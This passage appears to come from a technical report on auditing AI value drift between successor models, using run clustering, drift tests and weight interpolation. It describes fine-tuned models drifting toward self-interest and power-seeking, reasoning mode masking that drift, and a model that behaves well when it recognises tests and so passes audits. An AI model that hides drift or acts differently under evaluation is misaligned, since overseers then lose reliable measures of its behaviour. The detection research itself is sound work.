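To get a p-value, the analyst draws many samples of $n$ scores from a uniform distribution and finds the fraction whose dip is at least as large as the observed dip.

The dip test makes few assumptions, but it often misses real clusters. If there are two very tight clusters, the dip is half the smaller cluster's share of the runs, however far apart the clusters are. The dip is 0.20 if the smaller cluster has 40 percent of the runs, but only 0.06 if it has 12 percent. With 20 runs, scores drawn from a uniform distribution often have a dip of 0.06 or more by chance.

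Simulations confirm that the dip test is too cautious. In *Mode testing, critical bandwidth and excess mass*, Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal (2016) drew samples from distributions with one peak and counted how often each test wrongly found more. At a cutoff of 5 percent, a well-calibrated test should make this error in 5 percent of samples. For one of these distributions, the dip test made it in 0.6 percent of samples of 50 and 0.2 percent of samples of 200. A test with so few false alarms usually also misses many real second peaks.

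The cause is the evenly spread comparison samples, which have larger dips than most single-peaked data. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues instead drew comparison samples from a smoothed version of the data, adjusted to have one peak. Their test gave false alarms in 6.4 and 4.4 percent of the same samples. *Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), a study of animal ornaments, describes a similar correction to the dip test that detects two groups in smaller samples. Either version would suit an auditor better than the original dip test, although the smallest samples in the simulations had 50 observations, which is more than most reference populations have.

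The other common method is a mixture model, which describes the scores as a sum of bell curves. The analyst fits one curve, then two, and compares the fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{BIC}=k\ln n-2\ln\hat L$$

Here $\hat L$ is the likelihood, the probability of the observed scores under the fitted model, and $k$ is the number of estimated quantities. The model with the lower BIC is preferable. One bell curve needs two quantities, a mean and a standard deviation. Two curves need five, a mean and a standard deviation for each plus the share of runs in one of them. The extra penalty for the second curve is $3\ln n$, which is 4.8 for five runs and 9.0 for twenty.

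Mixture models are more sensitive than the dip test, especially to a small group far from the rest. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) reports simulations in which 0.5 percent of observations came from a distant second group. A likelihood-ratio test, which measures how much better a mixture fits than a single curve, detected that group best.

The mixture test gains this sensitivity by assuming that each cluster's scores follow a bell curve. If a single cluster's scores are skewed, two bell curves may fit them better than one, and the test may wrongly report two clusters. *Modeling the Metallicity Distribution of Globular Clusters* (2010) applied the mixture test and the dip test to the chemical composition of star clusters in our galaxy. The mixture test found two groups with 99.9 percent confidence, while the dip test gave only 90 percent.

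The two methods also disagreed about Sahu and Pandey's ten training runs of the website-operating model. The dip test fell short of the usual cutoff, but the BIC favoured two curves by 13, which analysts usually count as strong evidence.

With 5 to 20 runs, a mixture model can also fail because one of its curves shrinks around a single run, which raises the likelihood without limit as the curve narrows. An auditor can prevent this by setting a minimum width for each curve, such as the known measurement error. The auditor can also simulate many samples from the best-fitting single curve and check how often two curves fit them as well as they fit the real runs.

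Some clusters hardly show in the scores. Juneja and colleagues found their MNLI clusters through the models' weights, not their scores. If the lexical-overlap scores in each cluster follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation they report, the combined distribution has two peaks, but the valley between them is so shallow that moving one or two of the 100 runs would fill it. The dip test would almost certainly have missed the two peaks.

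An auditor with only 20 runs therefore can't take a high p-value as evidence of a single cluster. Looking at several behaviours together may help reveal the clusters. In the MNLI runs, models from the smaller cluster tend to do worse on lexical overlap but better on constituents, so the groups should be easier to see on a plot of both scores than on a plot of either one.

### Which cluster does the successor belong to?

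Once the auditor has an estimate of the clusters, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a successor with score $y$ belongs to cluster B:

$$P(B\mid y)=\frac{p\,f_B(y)}{p\,f_B(y)+(1-p)\,f_A(y)}$$

Here $p$ is the share of reference runs in B, and $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the bell curves fitted to the two clusters. For the lexical-overlap scores, A is the larger MNLI cluster, with a mean of 0.301 and a standard deviation of 0.110. B is the smaller one, with 12 percent of the runs, a mean of 0.096 and a standard deviation of 0.033.

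| Successor's lexical-overlap score | Probability that it belongs to the smaller cluster |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% |
| 0.08 | 75% |
| 0.12 | 57% |
| 0.15 | 23% |
| 0.20 | Less than 1% |

A score of 0.12 barely indicates which cluster a model belongs to. That score is about ten times as likely for a model in the smaller cluster as for one in the larger cluster, but the larger cluster has over seven times as many runs. No score on this test can raise the probability that a model belongs to the smaller cluster above about 75 percent, because the lower tail of the larger cluster's scores covers the smaller cluster's entire range.

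The result also depends on the smaller cluster's share of runs, which the auditor knows only roughly. A model scoring 0.12 has a 39 percent chance of belonging to that cluster if it contains 6 percent of runs, and a 71 percent chance if it contains 20 percent. The new recipe may also have changed the share, which is one of the things the auditor wants to find out.

More test items of the same kind won't help much, because with about 5,000 lexical-overlap items, the measurement error is already tiny compared with the real differences between models in the larger cluster. Even if an auditor measured the score of 0.12 perfectly, the probability would still be 57 percent.

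Comparing individual items can help, because an average hides which items a model gets right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models in cluster A refuse one half of a set of prompts 80 percent of the time and the other half 20 percent of the time, while models in cluster B do the reverse. Both clusters refuse 50 percent of the prompts on average, so the average can't tell them apart. But each response $r_i$ is four times as likely in one cluster as in the other. If the responses are independent within each cluster, the auditor can multiply these ratios:

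$$\frac{P(B\mid r)}{P(A\mid r)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\prod_i\frac{P(r_i\mid B)}{P(r_i\mid A)}$$

When $p$ is 12 percent, ten responses are enough if eight fit cluster B and two fit cluster A, because they raise the probability of B to 99.8 percent.

Kaplan fine-tuned a language model on harmful medical advice, and the overall average hid a real change in its behaviour. The share of aligned answers across seven kinds of behaviour fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, but on questions about self-interest it fell by about 18 points.

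The refusal profiles, which are distinctive enough to identify individual pretraining runs, show how much information individual items can hold. Chang and colleagues used 1,212 jailbreak prompts, each placing one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 templates. They estimated how effective each template and each request was in general, then subtracted both effects to isolate how a model responded to particular combinations. The gap in correlation between models that share a pretraining run and models that share only a recipe then widened from 0.210 to 0.525.

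Those differences distinguish one run from another, but to distinguish clusters, an auditor needs items on which the members of each cluster mostly agree with one another and differ from the other cluster. With thousands of items and only a few runs, some items will appear to separate the clusters by luck. The auditor should therefore choose the items using some of the reference runs and check them on the others. Chang and colleagues took a similar precaution, using half of each model's answers to choose the prompts that worked best on it and the other half to measure its refusals.

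Multiplying the ratios also exaggerates the evidence if the items are related. A model that relies strongly on a heuristic will fail many similar items together, so ten such failures are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. In Kaplan's tests, the correlation between rephrased versions of a question multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. An auditor can check the probabilities by leaving out one reference run at a time and seeing how often the method puts it in the right cluster.

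### Is the successor normal for its cluster?

The probabilities of belonging to each cluster always add up to one, so even a model that resembles neither cluster can seem to belong firmly to one of them. Suppose the apparent clusters in the website task, at success rates of 0.09 and 0.80, each have a standard deviation of 0.08. A successor with a success rate of 0.52 would have a probability above 99.9 percent of belonging to the upper cluster, although it is 3.5 standard deviations below that cluster's mean. The auditor therefore has to check separately whether the successor fits either cluster.

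If scores within a cluster follow a bell curve, a new model from that cluster should fall within this range 95 percent of the time:

$$m_c\pm t\,s_c\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n_c}}$$

Here $m_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the $n_c$ reference runs in the cluster, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in $s_c$.

| Reference runs in the cluster | Range on each side of the mean, in standard deviations |
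|---|---|
| 88 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 15.6 |

A set of 20 reference runs will contain only two or three from a 12 percent cluster, so the range for that cluster will be too wide to be useful. For most reference populations, this check works only for the largest cluster.

On lexical overlap, the ranges for the two MNLI clusters are about 0.08 to 0.52 and 0.02 to 0.17. A successor scoring 0.12 is inside both, so the auditor can conclude, without knowing its cluster, that the old recipe could have produced it. But the two ranges together cover almost the same scores as the single band around the overall mean, so separating the clusters doesn't help on this test. Separate ranges help when there is a gap between the clusters. In the website example, the single band covered every possible success rate, while separate ranges would flag the successor at 0.52.

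Another check avoids both bell curves and cluster assignments. The auditor puts the successor together with the $n$ reference runs and measures how far each model's profile is from its nearest neighbour's. If the recipe hasn't changed, the successor is no more likely than any other model to be the most isolated, so the chance that it is further from its nearest neighbour than every other model is at most

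$$\frac{1}{n+1}$$

A model from a known minority cluster will usually have a close neighbour among the reference runs and pass, while a model that fits no cluster will stand out. But with five reference runs, even the most isolated successor has a p-value of about 17 percent, and the auditor needs at least 19 runs to reach 5 percent. The auditor also has to choose the distance measure in advance, because trying many measures would produce false alarms.

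Either check can flag an ordinary run if it comes from a cluster that the reference runs missed. Before concluding that the recipe has changed, the auditor should look for the same behaviour in more runs of the old recipe.

### Has the share of runs in each cluster changed?

A new recipe can keep the same clusters and still send more runs into one of them. Detecting this takes several runs of both recipes. If the shares are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of runs needed for each recipe is roughly

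$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent cutoff.

| Change in the cluster's share of runs | Runs needed for each recipe |
|---|---|
| 12% to 40% | 35 |
| 40% to 60% | 94 |
| 12% to 24% | 157 |
| 12% to 6% | 353 |

This takes a lot of computing time even for a small model. Juneja and colleagues used about 500 GPU hours to fine-tune 100 BERT models on QQP. At that rate, detecting a rise from 12 to 24 percent would take about 1,570 GPU hours for the two recipes together. No developer would pretrain a large language model hundreds of times.

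Mistakes in assigning runs to clusters further increase the number of runs needed. If the auditor puts 10 percent of the runs from each cluster in the wrong one, a rise in one cluster's share from 40 to 60 percent looks like a rise from 42 to 58 percent. Detecting it then takes about 149 runs for each recipe instead of 94.

When the clusters are tight, comparing average scores wouldn't reduce the number of runs needed to detect the change, because nearly all the variation in scores comes from which cluster each run landed in. The average would also hide whether the share of runs in each cluster had changed or the scores within the clusters had, so an auditor who has enough runs should report each cluster's share and mean score separately.

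### What can one successor show?

Usually the developer has trained only one successor, which is very little evidence about the share of the new recipe's runs that fall in each cluster. If 12 percent of the old recipe's runs fall in a minority cluster, an unchanged recipe would produce a successor in that cluster 12 percent of the time, which is too often to rule out chance. Suppose the auditor initially assigned a 10 percent probability to the new recipe having raised the share to 40 percent, and otherwise expected no change. A successor in the minority cluster would raise that probability only to 27 percent.

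A second run of the new recipe would make the test much stronger. If the recipe still put 12 percent of runs in the minority cluster, both runs would fall there only 1.4 percent of the time. If a full second run costs too much, the developer could repeat just the fine-tuning, but that would reveal only clusters that arise during fine-tuning.

When results vary this much, a single comparison can easily mislead. Sahu and Pandey calculated how often this would happen for an improvement of 7.7 percentage points, a size other researchers had published, given the variation they measured in their least reliable task. With one run of each method, the worse method would appear better 33 to 44 percent of the time.

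A single successor can still be evidence that the recipe has changed if it lies far outside every known cluster and there are enough reference runs. The auditor can also test whether the successor behaves differently from its predecessor, which requires accurate measurements of both models but no reference runs.

### Measuring the drift of one model

Kaplan's method measures drift by giving two models the same questions and using a separate language model to classify each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the difference between the two models' shares of aligned answers. The self-interest test has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether a model would take more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. Other tests cover acceptance of human oversight and refusal of harmful requests.

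Kaplan first checked that the method finds no drift when there is none. In this null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers differed significantly in 2 of the 40 cases, about the 5 percent expected by chance.

The next test checked whether the method detects real drift. Kaplan fine-tuned two models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from zero to 100 percent. The comparison model was trained on correct answers to the same questions, which separates the effect of harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

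The smallest drift that the self-interest test can reliably detect is about 3 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model. This threshold is lowest for models that almost always give the aligned answer, because their answers vary least. Halving the threshold would take four times as many questions. The test of harmful requests has only 35 questions, and its threshold is 11 to 23 points.

When the method finds no significant drift, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 percent confidence interval. This shows how much drift the test could have missed. For Llama fine-tuned on correct advice, the measured drift was −2.2 points and the bound was 8.6 points either way. An auditor could report no significant drift, but couldn't claim that the model had stayed within 5 points of the original.

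### Reasoning can hide drift

A model can pass such a test in one setting and fail it in another. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned models with this turned on and off. The table shows the drift in self-interest in percentage points, where negative numbers mean fewer aligned answers.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama, which has no reasoning phase |
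|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | Not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | Not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

The 75 percent model seemed almost unchanged with reasoning on, with an equivalence bound of 2.9 points, but the same weights had drifted by 30 points with reasoning off. Measurements of the model's internal activity were consistent with the larger figure. On a measure of power-seeking, the model had moved 71 percent of the way to the fully harmful model.

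In a separate experiment, 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the 75 percent model's drift, reducing the measured drift from 21 points to 5. Meaningless filler of the same length also seemed to reduce it, but by less. Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in under 2 percent of cases, so the model didn't appear to be concealing bad intentions. The measured drift may have fallen partly because reasoning made every model give more aligned answers, which left less room for differences to show.

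The same effect could hide clusters. Suppose some runs of a recipe behaved like the 75 percent model and the rest like the model trained on correct advice. The two groups would score 30 points apart with reasoning off, but only about one point apart with reasoning on, where they would look like a single cluster. An auditor should therefore test the reference runs and the successor in both settings, and on the same server, since Kaplan found that scores for an unchanged model differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

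Kaplan's questions were also easy to recognise as tests. Two judge models rated them 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests. Drift was no smaller on the more test-like questions, but a model that deliberately behaved well under testing could still pass.

Kaplan repeated only three fine-tuning runs with a new seed, which gives little evidence about differences between training runs and can't rule out clusters. For the fully harmful Llama models, the drift was 30.6 points with one seed and 25.3 with the other. All three repeated runs used harmful data. Kaplan didn't repeat the fine-tuning on correct medical advice, although most of the drift figures depend on the one comparison model trained that way for each architecture.

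For developers who want to know whether part of their data is harmful, Kaplan recommends fine-tuning one model with that data and one without it. If 12 percent of the recipe's runs fell into one cluster and the rest into another, the two models would land in different clusters 21 percent of the time even if the data had no effect. Repeating both fine-tuning runs with several seeds would show whether the difference persists.

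## Can averaging the weights of a model and its successor reveal drift?

Averaging the weights of a model and its successor can show that the two lie in different loss basins, which gives an auditor a reason to look for differences in behaviour. Finding no loss barrier between them doesn't show that their values match, because models trained towards different goals can also lack one.

The method is attractive because an auditor can measure loss on any ordinary data and doesn't need a diagnostic set, which can only test for traits that someone has thought of. When Juneja and colleagues calculated convexity gaps from the MNLI training loss alone, the gaps still predicted how strongly each model relied on word overlap.

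### Running the test

No published drift test appears to use loss barriers, but an auditor could adapt the method that found the BERT clusters:

1. Train a set of reference models with the old recipe, measure the convexity gap between every pair, and sort the models into clusters.
2. Keep the weights of a few models near the centre of each cluster as representatives.
3. Mix the successor's weights with those of each representative in steps of one tenth, and measure the loss of every mixture on the same examples.
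4. Assign the successor to the cluster of the representative with the smallest convexity gap.

The auditor also needs a cutoff for successors that fit no cluster, because one representative will always have the smallest gap. The auditor could find how small the gap normally is by treating each reference model in turn as the successor. As an invented example, suppose the gap is normally below 0.06. A successor with a gap of 0.04 to cluster A and 0.20 to cluster B belongs to A, while one with gaps of 0.19 and 0.20 fits neither.

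The first step may show that the test is unsuitable. For example, RoBERTa models formed no clear clusters, so assigning a new model to a cluster would mean little.

Even where the clusters are clear, the result is coarse, because models in the same cluster can behave very differently. If a successor did much worse than its predecessor but stayed in the same cluster, the test would not detect the change.

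### What it costs

Comparing all pairs of BERT models took 114 GPU-hours, or about 83 seconds per pair. At that rate, comparing one successor with five representatives from each of two clusters would take about 14 minutes of GPU time. Training the reference models takes far more compute, but an auditor who wanted to know the noise floor would need them anyway.

Interpolation also takes little compute for larger models. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) tested pairs of models with up to 8 billion weights on only 24 passages of 512 tokens, at 11 points along each line. However, the auditor has to store the representatives, each of which takes about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights at the usual precision.

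Measuring only the midpoint would take even less compute, but it would miss dips elsewhere on the line, which the convexity gap takes into account. Kiss and colleagues found small gains in accuracy near the ends of the line between image classifiers whose neurons they had matched. In networks 16 times the usual width, moving a tenth of the way toward the other model raised accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average.

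### Matching models with separate pretraining

The test requires two models with the same architecture, because each weight in one must have a counterpart in the other. A successor with more layers or wider ones can't be averaged directly with its predecessor.

Two models with the same architecture but separate pretraining need matching before their weights are averaged, because their neurons will be in different orders. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* extends matching to models with about 7 billion weights. The method rewrites both models so that their weights line up better, without changing their outputs.

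Reordering neurons is one such rewrite, but transformers allow many others. For example, part of an attention head's calculation depends on two weight matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$, only through their product. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(W_V M)(M^{-1}W_O)=W_V W_O$$

so two heads can do exactly the same thing with very different weights. The method first looks for rewrites that bring the two models' weights close together. It then adjusts the rewrites by gradient descent to lower the loss of random mixtures of the two models on text from Wikipedia.

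The table shows the results for four pairs of models. The last column is the convexity gap calculated from the published losses at each tenth of the line.

| Pair of models | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching | Convexity gap after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 3.74 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Hugging Face test models, 1.8 billion weights | 7.50 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
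| OLMo, 7 billion weights | 8.10 | 1.53 | 1.65 |

Matching removed most of each barrier, but the convexity gaps show that the remaining rises in loss are larger than the barriers suggest. For the larger Pythia pair, the loss falls well below that of either model near the ends of the line, then rises by about 0.48 in the middle. The dips probably appear because the method tunes the mixtures on Wikipedia text. The same tuning can't improve the original models, because the rewrites don't change their outputs.

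A mixture can also lose some of the models' abilities even when the barrier on this text is low. An original Pythia model with 1 billion weights got 83.9 percent of questions right on SciQ, a science test, but the matched mixture got only 64.4 percent right.

An auditor couldn't easily interpret a barrier that remained after matching, because it might mean that the models work differently or only that the search missed a better match. The size of the barrier is also a poor guide, since the two Hugging Face models learned from different datasets but their barrier was about a third of the OLMo pair's.

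Matching is also much slower than interpolation. The largest pairs took about a day on four GPUs, or about 96 GPU-hours. At that rate, matching a successor with ten separately pretrained representatives would take about 960 GPU-hours.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models allow another kind of reordering. Some of their layers contain several small networks, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each expert contributes to the output for each input. Reordering the experts along with their gate weights leaves the output unchanged.

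Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, matched the experts first and then the neurons inside each pair of matched experts. They matched experts by comparing either the gate weights or the experts' own weights. Four experts can be ordered in 24 ways, and on average both methods chose one of the best five. They found low-loss lines between models in all their settings, but a wrong expert order could leave a barrier almost as high as with no matching.

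Tran and colleagues put new, randomly initialised experts into existing image and GPT-2 models and trained only those parts. The rest of the weights were the same in both models, which made matching much easier. These results therefore don't show that separately pretrained mixture-of-experts models can be connected.

### Why very wide models may always pass

Sufficiently wide networks may have no barrier between them whatever they have learned. Ito and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two very wide image classifiers has almost the same effect as averaging their outputs. For a network with $L$ layers, the output of the halfway mixture is approximately

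$$f\!\left(\tfrac12\theta_A+\tfrac12\theta_B\right)\approx\left(\tfrac12\right)^{L}\big[f(\theta_A)+f(\theta_B)\big]$$

where $f$ gives the scores that the network converts into probabilities. Correcting the scale turns this into the plain average of the two models' scores, $z_A$ and $z_B$. The usual classification loss $\ell$ is a convex function of these scores, so

$$\ell\!\left(\tfrac12 z_A+\tfrac12 z_B\right)\le\tfrac12\,\ell(z_A)+\tfrac12\,\ell(z_B)$$

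The right-hand side is the average of the two models' losses. The mixture's loss can't exceed that average, however much the two models disagree. If large language models behaved this way, the test could never detect drift between them.

The evidence comes from simple image datasets and networks up to 32 times wider than usual, so it may not apply to language models. The models also stopped being connected when the researchers weakened weight decay. A developer who changed only that setting might therefore create a barrier.

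### Barriers without a change in values

A barrier can appear for reasons unrelated to values. Wang compared Qwen2.5-1.5B with two models made by pretraining it further, one on code and one on mathematics. On the lines between these models and the original, the loss rose by 6.7 to 7.8. If a developer added more code to the training data, the test could give a strong alarm even if the model's values hadn't changed. Changing the optimizer might also create a barrier, as Zhang and colleagues proved for narrow networks.

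Even a small difference in goals can make averaging fail. *LEMUR* (2026) describes two controllers for a simulated running robot that started from the same weights. One learned from a teacher that weighted two parts of the reward at 0.6 and 0.4, and the other from a teacher that reversed those values. Mixtures of the two controllers did not perform adequately on either teacher's reward.

Some barriers come from the averaging itself, which can disturb the scale of a network's internal activity or outputs. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* attributes many failures of linear connectivity to statistical effects that can be corrected. An auditor should correct for these effects before treating a barrier as a sign of drift.

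### Changes in values without a barrier

The opposite error is more serious, because the auditor would pass a model that had changed. Wang interpolated between base models, which have only had pretraining, and the instruction-following models that developers made from them. The two kinds of model behave very differently, since a base model continues a text while its instruction-following version answers requests. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily from the instruction-following model to the base model, with no barrier.

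The exception was Llama-3.2-1B, where the loss rose by about 2.7 along the line. Most of this rise seems to come from the last of the model's 16 blocks, because interpolating that block alone produced a similar rise. Wang suggests that this model had heavier post-training, but did not measure whether its values had changed more than those of the other models.

Models trained for different goals can also be connected when the loss reflects those goals. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained copies of a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights by reinforcement learning. For news summaries, one copy got higher rewards for complete summaries and the other for factual ones. The researchers counted the models as linearly connected if, for each reward $R_k$, every mixture scored at least as well as the weighted average of the models:

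$$R_k\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i\Big)\ge\sum_i\lambda_i R_k(\theta_i)$$

The mixtures met this condition on summaries and several other text tasks. The rewards in these experiments were different, so an auditor can't take a missing barrier as evidence that two models have the same goals. But the rewards weren't opposed, so the results don't show that a helpful model and a harmful one would be connected.

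The choice of loss matters because the barrier is measured on particular data. On MNLI, the loss and the heuristic came from the same task, so they were closely related. Next-token loss on Wikipedia text is much less related to whether a model refuses dangerous requests. Loss on post-training examples might work better, especially examples that teach the model how to behave.

Even a loss that directly measures the trait may show no barrier. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests, its successor refuses 50 percent, and the mixtures between them refuse 80, 70 and 60 percent. The refusal rate falls in a straight line, so the barrier is zero despite the 40-point drop. The auditor would find the drop just by testing the two models.

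### Flat regions around large models

Benchmark scores can also hide changes along the line. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of large models. The models' scores hardly changed until the noise reached a certain size, then collapsed. They call the flat region a basin, but they define it by random changes to one model, not by lines between trained models.

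These flat regions appeared when the researchers scored each answer as right or wrong, but the surface was smooth when they used the probabilities the models gave to answers. A model's probabilities can therefore change a lot before its score does, so an auditor looking for a barrier should measure the loss as well as benchmark scores.

But fine-tuning doesn't move a model in a random direction. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for only ten steps, then moved the original model's weights in the direction of that change. The model's safety score collapsed quickly, while its scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. An auditor who interpolated between the two models and measured only general abilities could miss the loss of safety.

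Chen and colleagues also proved a limit on how far a score can fall when fine-tuning moves the weights a distance $d$:

$$S_{\text{after}}\ge\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(S_{\text{before}})-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here both scores are averages with random noise of size $\sigma$ added to every weight, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. The guarantee is far too weak for an auditor to certify a successor from its distance alone. For Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers use a noise level of 0.003 and a safety score of 90 percent. At those values, changing a single weight by 0.004 lowers the guaranteed score to below 50 percent, and fine-tuning usually changes billions of weights.

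### Where the test could apply

The test is best suited to a developer who repeatedly post-trains one base model, because the architecture stays the same and the neurons stay in almost the same order. Wang checked the order by randomly rearranging the neurons in one block of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which left the block's output unchanged. The similarity between the weights of the base model and its instruction-following version, where 1 is a perfect match, fell from about 1.000 to 0.002. Post-training can't have reordered the neurons much, or the similarity would have been low from the start.

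But there may be few clusters to find in this case, since refusal profiles hardly changed when Chang and colleagues repeated only the safety training.

The test is much less suitable for a successor with its own pretraining run, because the auditor would have to match the weights and couldn't easily interpret any remaining barrier. It won't work at all if the architecture has changed, or if an outside auditor can only query the models.

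To validate the test, researchers could post-train a small base model about 100 times with one recipe and check whether the convexity gaps form clusters. They would then fix the cutoff and apply the test to new models from three recipes: the original, a version with some subtly harmful training answers, and a version with a harmless change, such as a different optimizer. The test would be useful if it flagged models trained on the harmful answers much more often than the others. It should also predict behaviour better than the straight-line distance between weights, which takes much less compute to measure.
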